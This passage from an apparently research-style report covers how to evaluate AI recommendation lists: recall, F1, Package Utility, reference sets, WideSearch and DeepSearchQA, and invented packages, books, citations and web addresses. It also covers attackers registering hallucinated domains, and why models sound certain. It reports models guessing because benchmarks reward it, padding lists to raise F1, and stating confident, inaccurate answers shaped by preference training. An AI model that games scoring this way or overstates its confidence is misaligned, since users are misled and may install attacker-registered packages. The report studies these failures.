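| Original five, with Docling in place of pdfplumber | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | yes |
| All eight libraries plus INVENTED-NAME | 11% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | yes |

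Like recall, F1 stays the same when Docling replaces pdfplumber in the list, so an evaluator who cares whether the list includes the best option has to measure that separately. The simplest measure is the share of requests for which the list includes that option.

That measure treats a small shortfall the same as a large one. A more precise measure subtracts the benchmark score of the best listed library from that of the best available one. On the geological reports that Soric and colleagues tested, a list with PyMuPDF but without Docling falls short by only 0.01 at locating tables. On papers typeset with LaTeX, a list with only pdfplumber would fall short by 0.66.

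### Package Utility

Djire and colleagues designed Package Utility (PU), an F1 score for package recommendations. To create each prompt, they have a language model turn the description of one popular package, the seed, into a programming task. They convert package descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The reference set is the seed and the k − 1 packages in the same programming language whose embeddings are closest to the seed's.

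PU is the F1 score of the model's answer. If G is the set of packages the model names, R is the reference set and G ∩ R is the set of packages in both, then precision is |G ∩ R| / |G| and recall is |G ∩ R| / |R|. An answer that names no packages scores 0.

Djire and colleagues multiply the scores by 100 and average them over eight small open models and several decoding methods. With only the seed in the reference set, precision was 13.1, recall 23.4 and PU 15.5. With ten packages in the set, precision rose slightly to 14.8, but recall fell to 2.7 and PU to 4.3.

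A recall of 23.4% on one package means about 0.23 correct names per prompt, and a recall of 2.7% on ten packages means about 0.27. The nine extra packages added only about 0.04. Djire and colleagues conclude that models find only a narrow range of the relevant packages. But the same numbers would result if most of the nine were poor answers to the task.

Packages with similar descriptions do not necessarily suit the same task. Tablers and Docling both extract tables from PDF files, but tablers needs tables with drawn lines. If Docling's description emphasised document conversion, it could also place Docling far from pdfplumber, and PU would then count the best option as a wrong answer. Descriptions also don't show how well a package works or whether anyone still maintains it. Djire and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "a semantic proxy rather than complete ground truth".

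The paper leaves unclear whether the search for similar descriptions covers a whole registry or only the 1,000 popular packages that supplied the seeds. A whole registry contains many abandoned copies and minor add-ons, and their descriptions may be the most similar to the seed's. The 1,000 popular packages serve many different purposes, so they may not include nine that do the same job as the seed.

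The length of the answer also limits the score. If a model lists five packages and the reference set contains only the seed, PU can't exceed 0.33, even if the other four packages are excellent. Every seed is a popular package, so PU also rewards models for naming the kind of package they already favour.

Djire and colleagues also tried a reference set made from the packages in code that the model wrote for the same task. The average PU rose to 21.0, but this mostly measures whether a model's list agrees with its own code, so leaving Docling out of both would not lower the model's score.

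### Building a reference set

Experts can build a better reference set by writing down the criteria and listing every library that meets them. Others can then challenge the criteria, and the list can include libraries that no model names. But experts tend to list the libraries used in their own field, and one person working alone can easily miss some.

In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people compile complete answers to two questions each, using any tools and as much time as they wanted. Only 20% of the answers were entirely correct. Those questions required far more facts than a list of eight libraries, but the result still supports having several people compile the list independently. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers research each question without seeing the proposed answer, then resolved any disagreements and dropped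 ambiguous questions.

An evaluator can instead pool the names from several models and web searches and check each one for suitability. This is cheaper and may turn up libraries that the experts do not know. However, the pool misses anything that all its sources miss, which makes recall look too high, and models from different companies tend to suggest the same familiar libraries. If the pool contained only six of the eight PDF libraries, including the four in the original answer, the answer's recall would appear to be 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 0.50. Pooling also gives an advantage to the models that contributed to it, because their unusual suggestions are in the reference set and those of other models may not be.

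Benchmarks of the candidate libraries give an evaluator the direct evidence of quality needed to identify the best option. But they will miss the best library if nobody tested it, and the choice of test documents can change the results, as it did for the PDF libraries. Developers who benchmark their own library may also choose data or metrics that favour it.

These methods work best together. Pooling can supply the candidates, written criteria can remove the unsuitable ones, and a benchmark can rank the rest.

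The reference set also needs a date. If it is older than the answer, an evaluator may count a good new library as a mistake, which lowers the answer's precision. If it is newer, it may include libraries released after the model's training cutoff. Gupta and colleagues limit the problem by tying questions to a fixed date or source, such as the 2020 census. For software, an evaluator can record the date of the reference set and the release date of each library, then calculate recall with and without libraries released after the cutoff.

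### Estimating what else a model could name

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help estimate how many other libraries it might suggest. Suppose someone asks for charting libraries in ten new conversations and removes the invented and unsuitable names. Twelve different libraries remain. Four of them appeared in one answer each, and two appeared in two answers each.

The Chao1 estimate, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, is

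S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of different libraries seen, f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. Here it gives 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, so the model could probably name about four more. As with the singleton rate, many libraries seen only once suggest that others have not appeared yet.

The estimate is rough with so few answers. If one of the two libraries seen twice had appeared a third time, f₂ would be 1 and the estimate would be 20. A version that corrects for bias in small samples gives 14. Chao2, a related formula for cases where an item can appear only once per list, gives 15.6 for ten lists.

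All these figures describe what the model can output, not what exists. The estimate would still be 16 if there were fifty suitable charting libraries and the model had never learned about most of them. The estimate also depends on the prompt and the temperature. Under greedy decoding, all ten answers would normally be identical, so no library would appear in only one answer and the estimate would equal the number already seen.

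The estimate is most useful for deciding whether to keep asking. If it is well above the number of libraries seen so far, asking again will probably produce new names. If the two numbers are close, rewording the question or checking an outside source is more likely to help.

### The cost of keeping to well-known packages

Asking for more names also gives a model more chances to invent one. Spracklen and colleagues found that, among models from early 2024 or before, those that named more distinct packages also had higher hallucination rates. They suggest models should limit their recommendations to a smaller set of well-known packages. The models with the lowest hallucination rates also scored highest on EvalPlus, a test of whether generated code is correct, so the researchers think a model can both invent fewer packages and write better code.

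Part of this correlation may come from the counting method. The number of different packages apparently includes invented ones, so a model that invents more names will tend to have a higher count. Each invented name appeared only about twice on average across the study, so inventions add many different names. More capable models may also invent less because they have better knowledge, not because they name fewer packages. The correlation therefore does not show that making a given model more conservative would reduce its hallucination rate.

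EvalPlus can't show that the advice has no drawbacks either, because it tests whether code is correct, not whether the model chose the best library. In the PDF example, keeping to tabula-py, camelot-py and pdfplumber removes the invented name but lowers recall from 0.50 to 0.38 and still omits Docling. Listing all eight libraries plus INVENTED-NAME gives a much higher F1, despite the false entry.

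However, F1 can reward guesses too much. Adding a name raises a list's expected F1 if the chance that the name is suitable is more than half the list's current F1. For the three-name answer, a chance above 27% is enough. A model trained to maximise F1 could therefore add names that are usually wrong. F1 also penalises a harmless but unsuitable package as much as an invented name that an attacker has registered.

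The right balance between missing options and invented ones depends on whether anyone checks the package names before installing them. A user who checks each package can discard the invented names and is usually better off with a longer list. Keeping to well-known packages makes more sense for a coding agent that installs its choices automatically, since one bad name can do more harm than a slightly worse library.

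### Benchmarks that require complete lists

Recent benchmarks test whether models with web search can find every item that meets a set of conditions. WideSearch has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers are tables compiled by human annotators. The answer to one question is a 533-row table of the date and place of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025. Wong and colleagues, who built WideSearch, discarded questions that a model could answer without searching and questions that took an annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages.

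The benchmark scores individual table cells, whole rows and complete tables. In 2025, the best system, which used several copies of OpenAI's o3, produced a perfect table in 5.1% of attempts. The highest F1 for individual cells was 62.2%, achieved by a similar system using Claude Sonnet 4. Recall was lower than precision in every part of the benchmark, so missing information was a larger problem than false or irrelevant information.

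Perfect tables are rare partly because the tables are large. The English answers contain an average of 939 facts. If each fact independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 39% of tables of that size would be perfect. Completing a short list of libraries is far easier, so the 5.1% is a poor guide to how often a model could do it. *DeepWideSearch* (2025), which combines large tables with facts that are hard to find, reports an average success rate of 2.39%.

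Newer models do much better on WideSearch. OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored an F1 of 84.0% on individual cells in August 2026. OpenRouter's search tools differ from those in the original test, so some of the improvement may come from the tools. The score also does not measure how many tables were complete.

DeepSearchQA's questions are closer to requests for recommendations because most of the answers are short lists. It has 900 questions in 17 fields, and a language model checks each answer against the reference set. The best system in the January 2026 paper, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an F1 of 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers matched the reference set exactly. Another 13.7% contained some but not all of the correct items, 10.3% contained all of them plus at least one wrong item, and 10.0% contained none.

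Gupta and colleagues describe these errors as a problem of knowing when to stop. An agent that stops too early misses obscure items, while one that continues too long adds doubtful ones, such as Pluto in a list of planets. When they sampled eight answers per question instead of one, the rate of fully correct answers rose from 67% to 86%. This suggests that a single attempt often misses items the same system can find.

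In OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* results from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, giving a complete list with no extras for 77.0% of the questions it received. Using the same search provider, it scored 34.8% with one turn, 58.0% with up to five and 77.0% with up to 25. The models could read only excerpts from search results, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the original paper, but they are good evidence that stopping the search early causes omissions.

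One answer in these tests named Harvard and Yale but omitted Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, which were also in the reference set. Its precision was perfect, its recall was 2/5 and its F1 was 0.57, but OpenRouter gave it no credit because the list was incomplete. The model had never searched separately for one of the three rankings it needed to compare.

Companies report even higher scores for their own models. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page lists an F1 of 95.0% for Kimi K3, reported by its developer, Moonshot, without details of the test. LLM Stats lists a self-reported score of 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. These self-reported scores are weaker evidence than OpenRouter's results. An F1 score can also be well above the share of complete lists, as in the January results.

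Neither WideSearch nor DeepSearchQA measures whether a model finds the best option, because their questions have factual answers and every correct item counts equally. Gupta and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important items in future versions. Under the current scoring, a model that answered the PDF request with every suitable library except Docling would have an F1 of 0.93.

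## Invented and missing options outside software

Models also invent books, scholarly references and web addresses, and they omit good options from lists of papers and products. Evaluators can count inventions fairly easily when a catalogue or index shows what exists. Omissions are harder to count because few kinds of recommendation have a complete list of good options.

### Books that their authors never wrote

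On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, according to Newser's *Books on This Reading List Are Impossible to Find* (2025), citing Ars Technica. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* reports that the list's writer admitted using AI and said the errors were obvious and should have been caught. Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) reports that the first entry was "Tidewater Dreams" by Isabel Allende. Allende is a real novelist, but she has written no such book.

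The real authors' names made the invented titles more believable, as familiar parts do in a package name like react-codeshift. A reader could have caught the mistake by searching a library catalogue for the title, but looking up only Allende would have been falsely reassuring. According to a 404 Media follow-up quoted by Willison (2025), the newspaper's owner had licensed the supplement from another company, King Features, and nobody at the owner reviewed it. A single list can't show how often models invent books, but it does show that an easy check doesn't help if everyone assumes someone else has done it.

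### References to papers that do not exist

The evidence on scholarly references is much better. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers. They asked the models to supply the missing reference in full, without web search. They then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each title the models gave and reviewed near matches by hand.

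| Outcome | Share of 24,518 answers |
|---|---|
| Title matches no indexed paper | 55.4% |
| Real title, but no identifier that leads to the paper | 12.0% |
| Real title and working identifier, but another detail is wrong | 16.0% |
| All details correct | 14.9% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

A reference counted as "correct" if it accurately described a real paper, even if the original passage cited a different one. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the paper supported the claim.

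The share of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references.

These rates are far higher than those Churilov found for packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 3.6% of the packages it named, but *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which tested ten models, could not confirm 56.8% of the references the model gave. This is probably because the same few thousand packages appear in code again and again, while the exact title of a typical paper is much rarer in training text. The task also matters, because a model writing code can often use a well-known package instead, but a model asked for one missing reference is less able to substitute a well-known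 paper.

The biomedical passages may also have been unusually difficult. Topaz and colleagues had identified the original reference in 50 of the 69 passages as fabricated, so some passages may make claims that no well-known paper supports.

When the paper was real and the identifier worked, the models got the journal and year right in more than 95% of references but named the authors correctly in only 51.7%. When they got the authors wrong, they usually gave the right first author and invented the rest. This pattern would make sense if papers are often mentioned in training text by first author and year alone, though Topaz and colleagues did not test that explanation.

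A reference can be wrong even if its identifier works. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Someone who checked only that the number existed would have missed the error, just as looking up "camelot" in a registry shows only that a package with that name exists.

A paper can also be real but missing from the indexes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a search for millions of references from research manuscripts in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The first search matched 95.1% of them. After the researchers removed text that was not an academic reference and extracted titles more carefully, 1.54% remained unmatched. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, so the earlier level is an estimate of the check's own error rate. An error of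 about 1% hardly affects a rate of 55%, but it matters much more in published papers, where almost all references are real and those wrongly flagged could outnumber the invented ones.

### Web addresses that lead nowhere

A web address contains a domain, which somebody has to register. It may also have a subdomain before the domain and a path after it that leads to a particular page. A model can get any of these parts wrong.

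*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two small models from 2025 with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, and 37% of them did not work. Of these failures, about half had a real domain but the wrong path, 39.5% had a made-up subdomain, and 10.8% had an unregistered domain. An attacker could register the domains in this last group, which makes up about 4% of all the addresses.

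Ordinary users would probably see fewer failures, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke errors, for instance by assuming that a service existed, and discarded answers in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know. Its figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains conflicts with its own breakdown. Only about 87,630 of the addresses had an unregistered domain, so there can't be more than that many unregistered domains among them. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

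An address that works may still be the wrong one. Threat-intelligence systems classed 13,229 of the addresses, or 0.6%, as malicious. In another case, the models generated addresses on 8 March 2026 for a domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered the domain on 31 March and set up a phishing site. Anyone who followed the models' advice in mid-March would have seen an error, but in April they would have reached a page that collected payment details. The attacker may not have got the name from a model, since phishers have long registered plausible variations on brand names.

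### Items that never existed and items that have gone

A lookup can fail because an option no longer exists, even if the model did not invent it. Unit 42 does not describe checking web archives, so some of its dead addresses may once have worked. This is a minor problem for Python packages, because hardly any of the names that Spracklen and colleagues counted as invented had ever been on PyPI. It is a bigger problem for web pages, products and restaurants, which often disappear or change their names.

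| Recommended item | Where to check that it exists | Other reasons the lookup may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | Registry | The name is an import name, or the package has been removed |
| Book | Library catalogue | It has another title abroad, or is very new |
| Scholarly reference | Bibliographic indexes | The paper is not indexed, or the title is slightly wrong |
| Web address | The address itself, then a web archive | The page has moved or gone |
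| Product | The maker's site and shops | It has a new name, is discontinued, or is on sale only in another country |
| Restaurant | A current map or the restaurant itself | It has closed, moved or changed its name |

Suppose a model recommends a restaurant that is not on a current map. If the restaurant closed last year, the recommendation is out of date, but the model's description of the food may once have been accurate. If the restaurant moved or changed its name, the user can still eat there after finding the new details. If it never existed, the description is worthless too. The map cannot distinguish these cases, but old reviews or an archived copy of the restaurant's website can help.

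### Which papers models leave out

Models tend to recommend papers that are already famous. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two studies of this by Algaba and colleagues, which tested models from 2024 or earlier without retrieval.

In the first study, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for 166 machine-learning papers whose citations the researchers had hidden. Between 64% and 68% of the suggestions were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. In the second study, GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers in many fields. Between 40% and 50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the 10% most cited papers in their field.

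The first study is better evidence of a bias because it compares the models with human authors, who also favor well-known work. Neither comparison measures recall properly, since a paper's reference list shows what its authors chose to cite, and they may have missed relevant work themselves.

Models may appear to prefer famous papers partly because they get the titles of obscure ones wrong more often, and those references are then counted as invented. Suppose a model starts to write 50 references to famous papers and 50 to obscure ones. It gets 90% of the famous titles right but only 10% of the obscure ones, and an evaluator counts the rest as invented. That leaves 45 famous papers and 5 obscure ones, so half of the references exist and 90% of those are famous. This is close to the results for GPT-4o, even though the model did not favour famous papers at the start.

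Whatever the cause, the user gets few obscure papers. This may not matter to someone who wants the standard works on a subject, but it matters much more to someone looking for a finding from a small field or a recent result, because new papers have had little time to be cited.

### Product lists that change with each request

Product recommendations vary even when the request stays the same. In a study described in SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), about 600 volunteers put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search and submitted the answers. The 12 questions covered subjects such as chef's knives, headphones and cancer hospitals. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the volunteers ran each question 60–100 times on each service, producing 2,961 answers.

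SparkToro, which sells audience research software, counted two lists as the same if they contained the same brands, even if they named different product models from a brand. Google's AI search repeated a list about once in 124 runs, and repeated one in the same order about once in 1,429 runs.

This is a strict test, since two lists of ten brands count as different even if they share nine. Suppose ten brands each have a 70% chance of appearing in an answer, independently of one another. The chance that two answers both include or both omit a given brand is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the chance that they match on all ten is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Lists can therefore differ almost every time even though each brand appears in most of them.

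SparkToro's data show a similar pattern. City of Hope, a cancer hospital, appeared in 69 of ChatGPT's 71 answers but came first in only about a third of them. On average, the three most frequent brands for each question appeared in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's. In a related test, 142 people wrote their own requests for headphone recommendations for a relative who travels. The requests had very little wording in common, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55–77% of the 994 answers.

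For *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing*, the firm Amplifying ran 132 product queries three times each on both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, for a total of 792 conversations. To test whether wording matters, Amplifying checks whether the most common product appears in at least 70% of the answers to different phrasings of a question. By that standard, City of Hope's 97% would be very consistent, although SparkToro would count almost all of the same answers as different lists. Amplifying's measure is the one to use for predicting whether the leading option will appear, while SparkToro's is more relevant to someone who will read one answer and treat it as the full list.

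Volunteers in the SparkToro study used their own accounts and settings, so some of the variation may reflect personal settings rather than random sampling. SparkToro's partner, Gumshoe.ai, sells tools for tracking how often brands appear in AI answers, and the study has not been peer-reviewed. SparkToro measured whether the answers agreed with each other, not whether they were good.

One question did allow a check for completeness. According to SparkToro's co-founder, Rand Fishkin, greater Los Angeles has 11 dealers that sell Volvos, and the three services named only nine of them in response to at least 180 requests, a combined recall of 0.82. Asking again would probably not have revealed the other two, but a map search might have, since Fishkin indicates that Google Maps includes them. For science fiction novels, the services named more than 200 titles, and nobody can say how many suitable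 ones they missed.

### Why no catalogue can settle which is best

Checking a shop's website can show that a product exists, but not that it is a good choice. Consumer organisations can compare a model's recommendations with their own laboratory tests. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT for five child car seats under £300, ChatGPT included a seat that Which? had scored at 42% and labelled "Don't Buy". The seat is real and has passed the tests required for sale, but Which? rated it poorly because it did badly in frontal crash tests at higher speeds than the regulations require.

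Experts can also disagree about the same product. In October 2024, Meta AI recommended a Stokke bassinet that had failed a safety test by the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE because of the risk of suffocation. According to CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, Stokke then had an accredited laboratory retest the mattress, and it passed, but CHOICE stood by its result. An evaluator would therefore count the recommendation as acceptable or dangerous depending on which test they used.

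Both organisations publicise their worst finds, so these cases do not show how often chatbots recommend poor products. CHOICE says the chatbots sometimes suggested good ones. Laboratory tests are still the closest equivalent to the benchmarks of PDF libraries, though neither provides information about anything untested.

Restaurant recommendations are even harder to evaluate, because much of a restaurant's quality is a matter of taste. An evaluator can list every restaurant in a district that is open on Mondays, serves vegetarian food and charges less than a set price, then count how many of them a model named. But two diners who accept that list may still disagree about which of the omitted restaurants is best.

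## Why the answer sounds certain

Models tend to present real and invented options with the same confidence, because common scoring methods reward guessing and because training on human preferences discourages models from expressing doubt. Readers then trust the answers more than they should.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the words it writes, or the confidence it states when someone asks. Readers also judge how likely an answer is to be right, mostly from the prose. All three can differ for the same claim.

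Before January 2026, no package was named react-codeshift. In the earlier illustration, a model that had written "react-code" gave "shift" a probability of 0.55. This is the chance that the name continues that way, not the chance that the package exists. If a user asked for the probability that the package existed, the model might output "90%". Someone who saw the name next to an install command and a neat description might be 95% sure. These numbers are made up, but real ones wouldn't have to match the facts either.

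A correct answer can have a low token probability when other answers are also correct. If eight PDF libraries suit a task, a model might list pdfplumber first only 20% of the time, even though pdfplumber is a real library. Researchers therefore often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "true".

A model generates its stated confidence as text, so it may not match the model's token probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of the two found both agreement and gaps. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), stated confidence matched accuracy better than token probabilities did for several closed models, but results for Llama 2 70B Chat were mixed. How researchers asked for the confidence figure sometimes made a large difference.

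### Why guessing pays on tests

The proof about base models explains why they produce false statements, but not why chat models still guess when they could say "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this guessing to how tests are scored.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is at least 0 and below 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

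p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and the model's answer is correct with probability p. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better if this is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. A model should therefore answer only if p is greater than t.

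With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives 2.) The table shows the expected score for answering at different penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |

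When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess that might be right beats "I don't know". The same applies to each item on a list. If a grader gives a point for every suitable library and ignores invented names, a model raises its expected score by adding a fifth name that has only a 10% chance of being real.

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that includes something made up.

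OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how the scoring rule affects rankings. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 3 and declining earned 0, the older model would average −2.01 points per question and the newer one −0.56.

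### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests influence how models behave, even though they usually measure models after training, because developers use test scores throughout development to choose data, training methods and the models they release.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from cases where a benchmark also supplies the training reward. It discusses an experiment that used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for reinforcement learning. Only a number that matched the reference answer earned a reward, so declining never did. The paper argues that the model learned to always answer and kept doing so on tasks where it should have declined.

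Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This method reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how much credit abstaining would earn, the method improved the scores of all four models. This is good evidence about the incentive, but it does not show how much the incentive has contributed to guessing in current models.

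Choosing one penalty for every question is also hard, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when an error would be harmless and abstain when it would be serious.

However, models may not follow such a rule. The four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but Kalai and colleagues found that at penalties of 3 and 9, each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

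*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that small open models respond even less to changes in the threshold. It tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

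The models almost completely ignored the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. So they probably did not ignore it just because they could not estimate their chances of being right.

Moon's results suggest that adding a penalty to the instructions will not be enough to fix the problem. The argument about incentives could still hold, because a model that was rarely penalized in training may not have learned to respond to penalties.

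The grading argument explains guessing better than it explains an assured tone. If a test only runs a model's code, the text around it doesn't affect the score, so the model gains nothing by leaving out "probably". Training on human preferences explains the wording more directly.

### How preference training affects the wording

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this training favours confident wording, because people often prefer a complete, confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. The paper bases this argument on earlier research and does not measure the effect itself.

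*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The human raters were also biased against doubt, but they did not favour expressions of certainty. This fits the way recommendations usually read. A model seldom writes that it is certain a package exists, but it sounds certain because it names the package and describes what it does.

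In that study, chat models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the base and instruction-tuned versions did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models. When answers included a numerical confidence score, all the reward models it tested tended to give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, even when the rest of the answer was the same.

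Preference training can also make the probabilities inside the model a worse match for its accuracy. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Just Ask for Calibration* reported the same pattern for Llama 2 70B later that year.

Moon reports newer measurements from the four small open models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, calculated as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, was 0.093 higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. If accuracy stayed at 60%, for example, average confidence might rise from 65% to about 74%. The 95% interval is narrow, at 0.084 to 0.101, but it does not account for differences between training methods in general. Two of the four models had nearly the same post-training, and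 none is close in size to a leading commercial model.

Preference training can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models also overstate their confidence when asked to report it. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to encourage overconfidence either, because developers can reward models for confidence that matches their accuracy as well as for right answers. They have to design the reward carefully, because if it depended only on that match, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in each.

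In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues note that preference training methods such as RLHF have reduced some kinds of false statement, including common misconceptions. A model may therefore make fewer errors after this training but give readers less warning of those that remain.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest another possible cause: once a model has written an answer, it may continue with whatever text fits best, which is usually text that supports the answer. After an invented package name, the best fit would be an ordinary package description, and such descriptions rarely include doubts about whether the package exists. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't rule out the effects of preference training.

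### Asking a model to check its own names

In the self-check described earlier, Spracklen and colleagues found that some models could reject many of the names they had invented, so these models had information they did not use in their first answers. Each model also judged names from other models. The table shows recall, apparently averaged over real and invented names.

| Model | Names it had produced | Names from other models |
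|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The three better models judged package names from other models about as well as their own, so general information about package names is a simpler explanation than the one Spracklen and colleagues suggest, which is that the models implicitly understand their own patterns of error.

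The result does not show that a model had identified a name as false when it wrote it. The check asks whether a complete name is valid, whereas a model writing a recommendation has to produce the name itself. The check also raises the possibility that the package does not exist, which the original request for a library did not.

A check with 89% accuracy would also reject many real packages. Suppose a model gives 100 names, of which 4 are invented, and judges 89% of each kind correctly. It would reject three or four of the invented names, but also about 11 of the 96 real ones. Invented names would fall from 4% of the list to about 0.5%, but three quarters of the rejected names would be real. Many of these would probably be obscure packages, and one of them might be the best option.

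Moon's 2026 test, which used trivia questions instead of package names, also found signs that models leave information unused, but the effect was smaller. If the models had declined the questions where they gave their own answer the lowest probability of being true, they would have discarded about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions. But the results of such comparisons changed with the model and with how Moon treated answers that differed between prompts.

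### What a list implies

A list can hide differences in confidence between its entries. In the five-name answer to the PDF request, each name has the same type of bullet and the same kind of description. Suppose the model's probabilities that the five packages exist are 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40. Nothing in the layout shows that the last entry is far less certain than the others. If the probabilities are accurate and independent, there is only a 37% chance that all five exist.

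Numbering the entries makes them look ranked, so the first name looks like the best choice even if the model put it first only because it was the most likely name to follow the request.

Introducing a list with "Here are the main options" also implies that no important library is missing, whereas "Here are five libraries" implies only that the five exist and suit the task. To justify the stronger claim, the model would need evidence about the libraries it did not name, and naming five does not provide any. Even perfect confidence estimates for the listed libraries would not help, since a model can correctly assign 99% confidence to pdfplumber and still omit Docling.

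A more accurate introduction would describe how the model made the list: "These are five libraries I can suggest from my training data. I haven't checked PyPI, and there may be newer or better ones." This warns readers that the list may be missing options without casting the same doubt on every entry. If the model had reason to doubt INVENTED-NAME, it could put a separate warning beside that name.

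### How readers judge confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. In their two main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The participants did not see the models' internal probabilities.

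The table shows how well the models' probabilities and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained their answers in their usual style. The measure is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

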